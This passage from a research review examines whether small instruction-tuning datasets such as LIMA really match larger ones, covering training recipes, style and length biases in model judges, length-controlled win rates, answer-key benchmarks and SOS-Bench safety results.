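| $10^{-5}$ | 256 | 3 | 12 | 31–142 | 72–100 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 15 | 234 | 73–98 | 51–116 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 3 | 47 | 60–114 | 66–97 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 256 | 15 | 59 | 89–83 | 75–93 |
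| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 256 | 3 | 12 | 51–121 | 47–125 |

The most lopsided result, 146 wins to 27 with 7 ties, came from changing the schedule as well as the batch size and epochs. If ties count as half a win, the win rate was 83% between two models trained on identical data, compared with about 53% from AlpaGasus's filter.

Three epochs clearly undertrained Llama-2-7B. At a batch size of 256, a thousand examples give only four updates per epoch, or about a dozen in all. Moon and colleagues got their best results with 15 epochs and suspect that many published comparisons used undertrained models. They repeated the experiment with Mistral-7B and conclude that 15 epochs was generally better there too, but their results were mixed. Fifteen epochs did better at a batch size of 256 and worse at 64, where it amounts to 234 updates. Mistral evidently had enough training well before 234 updates.

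The experiment casts more doubt on how such findings are usually reached than on Zhao and colleagues' finding itself. Both settings that favored LIMA's data used three epochs and a batch size of 256, which left the models badly undertrained. Moon and colleagues say that they don't dispute the original result, and that the long Alpaca examples are still arguably better at the best settings they found. They report only one result for each setting, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

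Their remedy is to find the best settings for each dataset separately, then compare the datasets using those settings. This is sensible as long as researchers choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best of 16 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck.

### Equal epochs or equal updates?

The choice of epochs matters even more when the datasets differ in size. The number of updates is

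$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

Training on two datasets for the same number of epochs usually puts the smaller one at a disadvantage, because it gets fewer updates. With three epochs and a batch size of 128, a thousand examples give about 23 updates, while the full Alpaca dataset gives about 1,219. If the model trained on the smaller dataset loses the comparison, that may be only because its training stopped too early.

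This strengthens some of the early claims. AlpaGasus's model beat the full-data model with under a fifth of the updates, so extra updates can't explain its win. Zhou and colleagues' Stack Exchange experiment used the same settings for every sample size, so the model trained on the largest sample got 16 times as many updates as the one trained on the smallest, yet its grades were no better.

The handicap disappears, or reverses, if three epochs are too many for the large dataset. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that after about two epochs, predictions on held-out text got worse, judged quality stopped improving and the ability to follow general instructions declined. They used specialized business tasks, usually with 5,000 examples. At a batch size of 16, one of those they tried, one epoch of 5,000 examples is more than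 300 updates. LIMA's data provides fewer than that in 15 epochs at a batch size of 64, so two epochs can be plenty for one dataset and far too few for another.

Zhao and colleagues trained on their thousand-example datasets for 15 epochs and on full Alpaca for three, which narrowed the gap in training updates to about 117 against 1,219. They also used different learning rates and schedules, and cut off training texts at 2,048 tokens for the small datasets and 512 for the full one. These settings came from earlier papers. The comparison is therefore between whole training recipes rather than datasets alone, and nobody had tuned the full-data recipe as much as the small-data one.

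Researchers can instead hold the number of updates constant. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) did this with long worked solutions in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, with one example per update, going either once through 51,200 examples or 32 times through 1,600. The model trained on 1,600 examples averaged 39% across two years of AIME and a graduate-level science test, while the one trained on 51,200 averaged 17%, even though they had chosen the learning rate to suit the larger dataset.

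Much of that gap came from whether the model finished its responses before hitting the length limit. It finished only 24% of them after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Repetition also has limits, since a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight epochs and fell to 12% after 128.

Giving each dataset the same number of updates is not neutral either, because the large dataset then gets only one pass. In another of Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, 16 epochs on 400 examples gave an average score of 26%, and 16 epochs on 1,600 gave 36%. More data did help once the model made enough passes through it. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of size therefore need to tune the settings separately for each size. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) does this in part. It uses a separate learning rate for each size but gives every model 1,024 updates, whether that means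 16 epochs on 1,024 examples or two on 8,192.

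## Do model judges reward style over substance?

Feuer and colleagues argue that model judges give more weight to a response's style than to its correctness. Testing on more prompts doesn't average out such a bias. If a thousand examples mostly teach a model the style of a good assistant, a judge with this bias will overrate the model.

### Five criteria and an overall verdict

Feuer and colleagues took the Arena-Hard test and rewrote the instructions to the judge. The judge now had to compare the two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, with a brief reason for each, before giving an overall verdict. The researchers scored several fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, the same model without post-training, some GPT models and a tiny older model with 125 million parameters. They then calculated how closely the scores on each criterion tracked the overall scores,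 where a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step. These are the averages for four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet):

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Nothing in the instructions told the judges to put style first, so the researchers conclude that the judges quietly apply weights of their own.

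The 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks because all six verdicts came from a single reply to a single prompt, so a good general impression could have raised several of them together, which psychologists call a halo effect. The researchers' own factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies behind many scores, fits that explanation. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor, despite instructions not to mix the criteria. Correctness also depended partly on a second factor, so it varied somewhat independently.

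The choice of models may also have raised the correlations. A 125-million-parameter model and a base model without post-training will do badly on almost any measure of quality, and including a few such models makes any two measures agree more closely.

It is also doubtful that the style score measured style. The instructions define good style as varied and creative, and warn against long lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Given the correlation, the model with the highest overall score must also have had one of the highest style scores. Yet its sample response in the paper, about building a chatbot to answer questions from data files, opens with "What a fantastic idea!", consists almost entirely of lists and ends with "Good luck!" A judge that applied the definition would have marked this down. More likely, the judges gave an overall rating and repeated it under the heading of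 style. That would still be a problem with the judges, but it would mean that the correlation can't show that style *drives* their verdicts.

### Sarcasm, brevity and one wrong fact

The second experiment is better suited to that question because the researchers altered the top model's responses in one of four ways and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Version | Change | Loss of score |
|---|---|---|
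| Bland | GPT-4o mini rewrote the response with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| Wrong | The researchers changed one important fact | 13% |
| Concise | GPT-4o mini cut the response down as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o mini made the tone rude and jeering | 96% |

The losses are relative to the original score. A model with a win rate of 40% would drop to about 35% with one wrong fact in every response, and to under 2% with sarcasm.

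Feuer and colleagues take this as evidence that judges tolerate factual errors but mark down unconventional style. But the changes they compare are very unequal in size. In the chatbot example, the wrong version differs from the original in one line, which now recommends formatting the data inconsistently to make it easier to search. The rest of the long plan is unchanged and might still be better than the baseline's response. The sarcastic version, however, has a mocking tone throughout. A fairer comparison would put an error in every paragraph, or a single rude remark in an otherwise polite response.

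Sarcasm also went against the judge's instructions, which called for a friendly tone unless the user wanted something else. GPT-4o mini had been instructed to try to annoy the reader. The judge's instructions therefore explain why sarcasm was penalized, but not the size of the penalty.

The loss from conciseness is harder to dismiss, because the judge was told twice that short answers typically score higher. But the rewriting removed useful content as well as padding. GPT-4o mini was instructed to delete helpful tips and any comments in code, and in the chatbot example it dropped the explanation of what extra processing the data might need. Some of the 63% is probably a fair penalty for missing content.

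The bland version counts against the claim that style outweighs substance. It changed the wording throughout and broke the rule about varied vocabulary, yet it lowered the score less than a single wrong fact did. In another test, the researchers padded responses with references to make them look authoritative, and the score fell by nearly half. The judge often described the references as unnecessary. So GPT-4o mini doesn't reward every kind of polish. It lowers scores sharply for rudeness and missing detail but only slightly for a single error. This is still a problem for small datasets, because a model that has learned a helpful tone and a thorough manner could make one serious mistake per response and lose little of its score.

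### Taking length out of a win rate

Length is the easiest part of style to measure. Dubois and colleagues added one sentence to the AlpacaEval prompts, asking GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. Against the model's ordinary responses, the concise ones had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

The length-controlled win rate corrects for this with a logistic regression, a formula that predicts a probability from several ingredients. For a given model and instruction $x$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's response is

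$$P = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Because tanh levels off, making a response longer has little further effect once it is already much longer than the baseline's. The number $\theta$ stands for the model's general quality relative to the baseline, $\phi$ for the effect of length, $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction and $\psi$ for how much that difficulty affects this model.

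The calculation has three steps:

1. Fit the formula to the whole leaderboard, which had more than 120 models, to estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 instructions.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and estimate $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, so that a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, work out $P$ for every instruction, and take the average times 100.

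For example, suppose that $\theta$ is −1.2, $\phi$ is 1 and the instruction makes no difference. If a response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted probability of a win is 39%. Without the length term it is 23%, so length adds 16 percentage points.

With this correction, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although Dubois and colleagues give a *p*-value of 0.07, so the rise could be due to chance. The correction also creates a new way to cheat, which is to cut a model's weak responses to a few characters. The regression then attributes the losses to brevity and compensates for them. In a trial with GPT-4, this raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. The published version restrains $\phi$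 to discourage the trick, which lowered the score to 12.2%.

The method corrects only for length. Headings, lists and a confident tone still affect the score, though the regression could include them as further terms. The method can also overcorrect, because longer responses sometimes win by containing more useful information.

### A small-data model against GPT-3.5

Length control made a large difference to one result about small datasets. In *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025) selected 5,000 of the 70,000 examples in the WizardLM dataset. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into many separate features, to find examples that together activated as many different features as possible. They trained Llama-2-13B on the selection and tested it on AlpacaEval. They also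 trained the same base model on 5,000 examples selected in other ways, including by response length and by #InsTag, which labels what each instruction is asking for and looks for variety.

| Model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, selected by features | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% | 19.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, longest responses | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, selected by #InsTag | 3.4% | 6.1% |

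Before length control, a model trained on 5,000 examples had twice the win rate of GPT-3.5, a commercial chatbot. With length control, its lead shrinks from 10.4 points to 3.5, mainly because GPT-3.5's win rate doubles. GPT-3.5's responses were presumably much shorter than those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The remaining lead is slight at best. If the two length-controlled rates came from separate samples of 805 wins and losses, the margin of error on their difference would be about 4 points, though the true margin may be smaller.

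With GPT-4 as the judge, the #InsTag model's raw win rate was less than a fifth of the winner's, and most of that gap remains after controlling for length. But on IFEval, where a program checks only the form of responses, the #InsTag model passed 32.7% of prompts and the winner 32.0%. (The model trained on all 70,000 examples passed 35.5%.) The similar IFEval scores don't prove that the two models were equally good, but they show no sign of the large difference GPT-4 reported.

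### The thousand longest responses

A judge biased toward length would also favor a model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on those examples and compared it with the same model trained on LIMA's examples. On 1,030 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the long-response model's answer 46.3% of the time and the LIMA model's 28.3%. The 18-point lead is far outside the margin of error of about 5 points. The long-response model also beat one trained on the 1,000 examples that AlpaGasus's filter rated highest. That filter would have removed most of the longest responses, since ChatGPT typically scored them 3.5 and the cutoff was 4.5.

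Zhao and colleagues tested the suspicion about length in several ways. On the 1,030 prompts, their model's responses were similar in length to LIMA's, but on AlpacaEval they were a third longer. With Mistral-7B as the base model, however, their model's responses were shorter than LIMA's and still had a slightly higher win rate, 7.1% against 6.8%.

They also made rival models write more by preventing the Llama-2-7B models trained on full Alpaca and on AlpaGasus's examples from ending a response before the 150th token. A model that can't stop may ramble, so their test with Mistral-7B is more convincing. In that test, they asked the models for a certain number of paragraphs or for as few words as possible, until the average lengths nearly matched (e.g. 184 tokens against 197 for full Alpaca). GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still preferred the model trained on the longest responses.

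Other evidence is more mixed. When the researchers doubled the maximum response length, their best model's responses became more than a third longer on average, while its win rate barely changed. But a higher limit only affects responses that had reached the old one, and those probably weren't the good ones. More tellingly, except at the very start of training, responses got shorter as the win rate rose. The researchers also collected 425 human preferences between their model and the one trained on full Alpaca, and told the evaluators to disregard length. Their model won 71.0%.

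Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the wins over full Alpaca and AlpaGasus. The evidence is weaker for LIMA, because neither the matched-length tests nor the human study included it. With Llama-2-13B, LIMA's examples produced the better model, which had an AlpacaEval win rate of 5.6% against 4.8%.

Even if length doesn't explain the judge's preferences, style still might. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo criticize each of the thousand responses and write a better one with the same content, perhaps with more detail or bullet points. Training on the rewritten responses raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 3.2% to 6.0%, while the model's responses became slightly shorter. Better presentation in the training data evidently improved the judge's ratings. It may also have improved the model's accuracy, because its average on a set of known-answer benchmarks rose to 56.4%, from 53.1%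 for the base model.

On those benchmarks, however, the model trained on the longest responses scored only about a point above the base model, while LIMA's scored 55.9%. In the original comparison, the judges had ranked the two datasets in the opposite order. Yang and colleagues' Llama-2-13B model passed only 19% of IFEval prompts after training on the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses, compared with 36% after training on the whole dataset.

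### Do people judge any better?

A defender of model judges can answer that preference tests are meant to predict what people like, and do so well. GPT-4 agreed with LIMA's human annotators 78% or 79% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Across eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between scores on Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Arena-Hard's correlation was much lower with two large collections of known-answer tests, LiveBench (0.51) and HELM (0.40).

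Eight models are too few to say much about these differences. The 95% interval is roughly 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81, and −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40. Agreement on individual responses can also mislead, because a judge can match many labels by relying on superficial cues. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), rules that ignore the quality being judged reproduced 55% to 67% of the human and other reference labels in five public datasets.

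People like style too, which is a more basic problem. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like LIMA's headline figures, this percentage counts ties in the new model's favor.

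The researchers were surprised at how good their models seemed, and gave them tests with known answers. One was Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. ChatGPT got 31% right.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT output | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22% | 27% |

The models that impressed the crowd workers gave fewer right answers than their base models on a test that requires an exact match. Some of the decline may come from format, since a chatty reply can contain the right fact and still fail. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. But the models didn't improve on MMLU or on a coding test either, which suggests they knew no more than their base models.

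The models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. According to GPT-4, the share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training and almost as often as a second response from ChatGPT. Asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the model gave an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but got the content completely wrong. The researchers conclude that crowd workers who lack expertise or time easily miss such errors. GPT-4 showed the same trends when it acted as judge, so it agreed with people partly because it made the same mistakes.

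LIMA's evaluation also relied on crowd workers, and its base model came from the same LLaMA family. The 43% of cases in which raters judged its response equal to or better than GPT-4's could therefore include many confident errors. These ratings still have some value because users like clear, well-organized responses. But replacing a model judge with people won't correct a bias toward style unless those people know the subject and take the time to check the answers.

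Model judges can nevertheless favor formatting more strongly than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compares plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which can add headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, close to chance. Four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

### What newer judges do better and worse

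Most of the small-data results above rely on model judges from 2023 and 2024, and some of those judges' weaknesses are smaller in newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave the same bias tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each test changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the same prompt was sent again. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 37 and 21 more verdicts in 100 for the two older judges, but at most 6 more for each of the newer ones.

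GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded responses, whereas the 2026 judges penalize them, and all five showed a bias when researchers padded the better response. Penalizing padding is sensible, but a judge can penalize it too heavily and choose a worse response because it is shorter. A model that learned to write at length from LIMA's examples might therefore do worse with a 2026 judge than it did with GPT-4.

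Lukassen and colleagues gave judges versions of responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, and the newer judges reacted at least as strongly as the older ones. Some of the changed verdicts may be reasonable, because the better response in each original pair was only clearer and more coherent, and an emotional rewrite can make a response less clear. Both original responses were correct, so the judges never had to choose between a pleasant error and an unpleasant truth. The test therefore can't settle whether newer judges still put style above facts.

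Formatting still biases several recent judges, including Claude and Gemini models in *Judging the Judges*, though GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases and finds even Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several. But informal language affects newer and larger judges less. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), adding colloquial filler words changed 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts but only about 2% of a GPT judge's.

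*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that model judges agree with themselves more often than human experts do, and far more often than crowd workers do. They are much less reliable at distinguishing models of similar quality, at least when they rate one response at a time. On a scale from 0 to 5, the smallest difference that could be distinguished from noise ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, depending on the benchmark. The median improvement reported in published papers was 0.28 points, and all 17 improvements on MT-Bench were within the noise.

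The choice of judge and instructions still matters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models and found them broadly trustworthy in aggregate. When the models marked 600 answers as right or wrong, the design of the judge rarely affected accuracy. But more detailed instructions reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching from one model to another changed it by as much as 56.1. Two judges can therefore make about the same number of mistakes, while one errs mostly by passing wrong answers and the other by failing right ones.

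## What happens to small-data models on tests with known answers?

Scoring responses against an answer key keeps a judge's preferences out of the score. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) graded the same models with both an answer key and a judge. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set, then tested both on GSM8K. They repeated the comparison with SubQA, a set of two-step questions. One asks which government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*, so a model has to identify Shirley Temple and then recall that she was Chief of Protocol. The judge was GPT-4o, which compared the two models' responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper.

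| Test and measure | LIMA model | Task-trained model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% | |
| GSM8K, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA, correct answers | 21% | 36% | |
| SubQA, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, GPT-4o as judge almost never preferred the math-trained model, which was right three times as often as the LIMA model. The math-trained model must have been right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's response on all but 15.6% of the problems, so it chose a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of all problems, or about one in six.

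The presentation of the responses probably explains this. In GSM8K's training solutions, each sub-question is followed by two asterisks and a line of arithmetic, and the solution ends with a row of hash marks and a number. A model trained on them writes the same way, and its work looks like rough notes next to the LIMA model's conversational reply. The SubQA-trained model opens with "Let's answer this step-by-step" and closes by stating the final answer, much as an assistant would. For that model, the judge's preference matched the answer key, so a preference test doesn't always go wrong on questions of fact.

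The shorthand may have had the opposite effect on the scoring. A program that looks for the number after the hash marks would mark a correct answer in ordinary prose as wrong, so format could explain some of the 32-point gap. The math-trained model also had the advantage of training on problems from the same collection as the test. Undertraining is a less likely explanation for LIMA's result, since three epochs at a batch size of 8 gave about 375 updates, more than Llama-2-7B got in the best settings Moon and colleagues found.

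The comparison uses the same number of examples for both models but changes their content. It shows that LIMA's thousand examples don't make a model good at grade-school math, even when a judge rates it as good. We can't conclude from this that a thousand examples are too few, because neither model was trained on more.

### What does doubling the data buy?

Raghavendra and colleagues tested quantity separately. They trained Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of a task, or as many as the dataset had, and fitted the formula

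$$P = aD^{1/b},$$

where $P$ is the accuracy in percent and $D$ is the number of examples. The constant $a$ is the predicted accuracy after a single example, and a larger $b$ means slower improvement. Doubling the data multiplies the accuracy by $2^{1/b}$, whatever the starting point. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so each doubling should raise accuracy by 9.5% of its current value. From the measured 46.5% at 1,000 examples, that would mean about 51% at 2,000.

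The published coefficients give the following predictions for Llama-3-8B. HumanEval+ is a test of writing short programs.

| Training data (full size) | Test | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | Full dataset | Relative gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (7,500) | GSM8K | 36% | 48% | 62% | 9.5% |
| SubQA (2,700) | SubQA | 21% | 28% | 32% | 9.3% |
| StarCoder Self-Align (10,000) | HumanEval+ | 33% | 36% | 40% | 3.0% |
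| Conifer (5,000) | IFEval | 46% | 56% | 64% | 6.0% |
| Dolly (15,000) | IFEval | 38% | 43% | 49% | 3.3% |

Whether a thousand examples are enough depends on the task. A developer who stopped at a thousand would score about 14 points lower in math than with more data, but in coding, ten times as much data adds only about four points.

The two IFEval rows offer some support for "less is more" on a test that a program marks. Training on a thousand examples from Conifer, whose prompts put many constraints on the response, beat training on all 15,000 from Dolly, whose requests are plainer, such as "How do I start running?" But Conifer's prompts resemble IFEval's, so "better data" here largely means data more like the test.

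The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it eventually predicts scores above 100%. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so it adds more points each time: 3.4 between 100 and 200 math examples, 4.5 between 1,000 and 2,000, and 5.6 between 5,000 and 10,000. Llama-3-8B would reach 100% at about 280,000 examples. Llama-3-70B, with an $a$ of 32.07 and a $b$ of 9.07, would reach it at about 30,000, only four times the size of GSM8K's training set. The formula also isn't useful for a model with no fine-tuning, since it predicts a score of zero.

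Even within the tested range, the fit is rough evidence for this particular curve, which has two adjustable constants and only four or five dataset sizes to match for each task. On SubQA, the curve predicts 28% at 1,000 examples, but the model in the head-to-head comparison scored 36%. SubQA has only 100 questions, so the margin of error is about nine points and the difference may be due to chance.

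Larger datasets also meant longer training. Every model went through its data three times, and although the batch size rose from 2 to 8 to 16 as the datasets grew, the number of updates still increased, from 150 for a hundred examples to 375 for a thousand and about 1,400 for the full GSM8K set. Some of the gain along the curve could therefore come from extra updates rather than new examples. Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments with repetition suggest that a small dataset might have done better with more passes, at least in math.

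Leaked test problems are a less likely explanation. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the math test on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and accuracy rose with the amount of training data in much the same way.

### Format first, reasoning later

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model should improve quickly as it learns the format and little afterwards. To see what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong responses from each base model and from the versions of it trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full dataset. They used GPT-4o to check each response for formatting and reasoning errors, and in math also for arithmetic errors. A response could have more than one type of error.

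Format errors mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, but reasoning errors, and arithmetic errors in math, kept falling as the training data grew. Both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 models showed this pattern. Zhou and colleagues were therefore right that a model picks up a format from very few examples, but these tasks required more than the right format. Someone skimming the 100-example model's responses would see orderly sub-questions and a clearly marked answer, and might not notice that the answer was wrong.

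GPT-4o was again the grader, but its task was narrower than choosing the better response. For math reasoning, it received the correct solution and checked for a particular kind of error. The correlations are the weaker part of the analysis and are less informative than the error counts. In Llama-3-8B, the total number of mistakes correlated with reasoning errors with an $r^2$ (the square of the correlation) of 0.98 in math and 0.99 on SubQA, compared with 0.93 and 0.83 for format errors. With four versions of a model, almost any two counts that both fall during training will correlate strongly. Also, once a response has the right format, a wrong answer must come from another kind of error.

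Fine-tuning may reduce reasoning errors by teaching the model to use an ability it already had, rather than by creating a new one. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* is one attempt to make that distinction precise.

### Can fine-tuning teach new facts?

Another part of the hypothesis is that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining. To test this, Raghavendra and colleagues wrote up 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's training data ends, with a direct question and a two-step question about each. For example, the direct question might be which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step question might be who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus).

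One experiment compared the base model with a version trained on SubQA to recall a relevant fact and then reason from it. Each model learned about the events either through fine-tuning or by reading about the relevant event in the prompt.

| How the model got the event | Base model, direct | Base model, two-step | Reasoning-trained, direct | Reasoning-trained, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
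| Fine-tuning | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

Fine-tuning on the events added some knowledge. Scores on the direct questions exaggerate how much, because those questions were also the training prompts, so a model could do well by memorizing the replies. Both models also improved on the two-step questions, which are a better test.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that training in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but the evidence for this is weak. The reasoning-trained model's final score was higher, as was its starting score. Fine-tuning on the events raised its two-step score by 28 points and the base model's by 25, too small a difference to mean much on 100 questions. The reasoning-trained model had fewer questions left to gain, so this comparison slightly understates its improvement. When the event was in the prompt, it gained 44 points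 and the base model gained 22, so training in reasoning evidently made the model much better at using a fact in its prompt.

LIMA's examples, which are general conversations with no special emphasis on reasoning, also helped here. A model trained on them and then given the event in the prompt answered 48% of the two-step questions correctly, compared with 34% for the base model and 71% for the reasoning-trained one. The comparison with the reasoning-trained model is uneven, because its data had 2,700 examples to LIMA's 1,000 and shared the format of the test.

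### A much larger test

Raghavendra and colleagues mostly trained models for one skill at a time, whereas LIMA aimed to produce a general assistant. Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to test assistants broadly without a preference judge. They had surveyed 19 papers on post-training and found that 80% of the recent methods had been tested only by pairwise preference, up from 50% in 2023. SOS-Bench combines 19 existing benchmarks and has 152,380 items, almost seven times as many as the largest earlier suite that outsiders could run.

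Feuer and colleagues sort the benchmarks into three factors, meant to represent the common slogan that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. The margins of error below are typical values for one model.

| Factor | Stands for | Items | Largest components | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | Honest | 22,550 | MMLU-Pro (12,000), BBH (6,750) | 0.5 points |
| Instruction following | Helpful | 740 | IFEval (540), LiveBench (200) | 3.5 points |
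| Safety | Harmless | 129,090 | BBQ (58,500), SaladBench (30,400) | 0.3 points |

The total number of items is a little misleading because about 85% of them concern safety and only 0.5% concern instruction following. Knowledge and honesty are also only loosely linked, since a knowledgeable model can still mislead people. Feuer and colleagues correctly argue that a model can't intentionally tell the truth without knowing it, and they acknowledge that honesty involves more than knowledge.

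They then plotted each factor against dataset size for Llama-3-8B models trained with SFT on various public datasets. All three factors rose with size, and instruction following rose by far the most. Dataset size predicted the scores better than curation method did. Only Arena-Hard, the test with a model judge, did not follow the pattern. When the researchers added a set of Mistral-7B models, the correlations weakened but the trends stayed the same.

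Instruction following also has the widest margin of error of any factor, but the trend spans many datasets, so noise in single scores matters less than it would in a comparison of two models. Arena-Hard's failure to fit agrees with what Feuer and colleagues found about judges and style. They also found that replacing the Arena-Hard questions barely changed the ranking of the models, so the score seems to depend little on the questions' content.

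This is the most direct challenge to LIMA's title, and Feuer and colleagues present it as one. The trend implies that a model trained on LIMA would do worse than one trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, but the paper gives no separate scores for such a model, so it doesn't show how much worse.

### Is more data safer?

A preference test on ordinary prompts is least informative about safety, and LIMA's own safety check had only 30 prompts. A test with 129,090 items has almost no sampling error, but how to interpret its score remains uncertain.

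Feuer and colleagues weight the benchmarks by size when averaging them, so BBQ alone supplies 45% of the safety score. BBQ tests whether social bias affects a model's answers, which is a real concern but a different one from whether the model will help someone cause harm. StrongREJECT, which tests responses to forbidden requests, has 310 items and almost no effect on the total. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, counts wrong answers in a model's favor, so a less knowledgeable model looks safer. A higher total could reflect several kinds of improvement, so a developer worried about one of them would need the separate scores.

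Nor is a larger dataset always safer. Feuer and colleagues give full results for three SFT datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Tulu | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

Magpie, the largest dataset, has the lowest safety score by four points, far more than the margin of error. An existing assistant generated it from an empty prompt, writing both sides of each exchange. Magpie also has by far the highest Arena-Hard score, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard's judge would have picked the dataset that did worst on safety.

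Ordinary training data can even partly undo safety training. Meta had trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse harmful requests. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning this model on Alpaca raised its harm rate from zero to 20% on AdvBench, a collection of such requests. Alpaca has 52 times as many examples as LIMA, but few of its ordinary tasks would teach a model when to refuse.

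LIMA had 13 examples of refusal. A larger dataset with the same proportion of refusals would contain more, but writing a few hundred on purpose would also add them. SOS-Bench's trend doesn't separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of relevant examples, and for safety the latter may matter much more.

### Size, source or training recipe?

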